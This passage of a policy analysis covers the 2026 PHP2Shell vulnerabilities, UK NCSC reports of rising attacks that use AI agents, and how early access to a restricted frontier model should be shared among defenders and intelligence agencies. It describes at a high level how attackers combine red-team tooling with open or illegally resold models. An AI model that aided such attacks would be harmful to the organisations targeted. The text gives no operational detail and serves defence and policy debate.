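The attacks seem to have done little damage for the number of attempts. By 28 October the security company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts on its sensors but only two successful break-ins, both by the same attacker on deliberately vulnerable machines (GreyNoise, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). SC Media UK described mass attacks as still "elusive" (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). But at least one report, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026), was more serious. It said that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to enter a network linked to the US government, and that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

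Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security world had overreacted. The question is hard to answer because its rush to patch may be why so few attacks succeeded.

OpenAI argued that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. The attempt on 17 October doesn't contradict this, since it came about two months after the discovery. The episode is therefore good evidence for giving strong models to defenders early, although the defenders in this case were private firms. If the NSA had found the flaws first and kept them secret, others would still have known about them by August, and the agency would have started to lose the use of them when the fix came out in October.

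That week, most government departments needed to know which of their servers ran PHP and to have staff free to update them. They didn't need their own model, and an early private warning would have helped them more than Mythos. CISA's deadline for federal agencies fell eight days after the fix came out.

### What attackers use

Many attackers don't need a restricted model either. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers combine software designed for red teams with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

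The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they find forgotten keys and unprotected connections that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

This makes waiting for Mythos less harmful to a civilian department than the technology chiefs feared in June. A department can close most of these holes without a frontier model, and the British hackathons found that many models somewhat below the frontier scan code about equally well. It also means that keeping Mythos away from criminals, though sensible, does little to stop their current attacks.

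But the NCSC could count only the attacks that somebody noticed. It said current agents are easy to detect, but warned that future ones may not be. A foreign intelligence service with an undisclosed software flaw and a model that was hard to detect would be much less likely to appear in its figures. A week later, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models change the risk for all organisations.

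Defenders are also getting faster. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation at that time. However, David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

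All this weakens the case for giving either side a long period alone with a model. It would be better to give a few skilled teams access at the same time, including the NSA's red teams, CISA's code reviewers and the makers of the most widely used software. Other departments could get access once they have people to handle the results. This would limit the risk of leaks without giving intelligence agencies weeks to look for flaws before anyone else can use the model.

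Exclusive access is probably worth most to an intelligence agency, because a flaw is useful for spying only until somebody fixes it. But the advantage is short-lived. AISI found that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a flaw that only Mythos could find in April may be within reach of ordinary hackers by the autumn. The longer the agency keeps the flaw secret, the more likely someone else is to find it. The equities process requires the board to reconsider a secret flaw only once a year, by which time an open model may be able to find it. For flaws that models find, a review every three months would make more sense.
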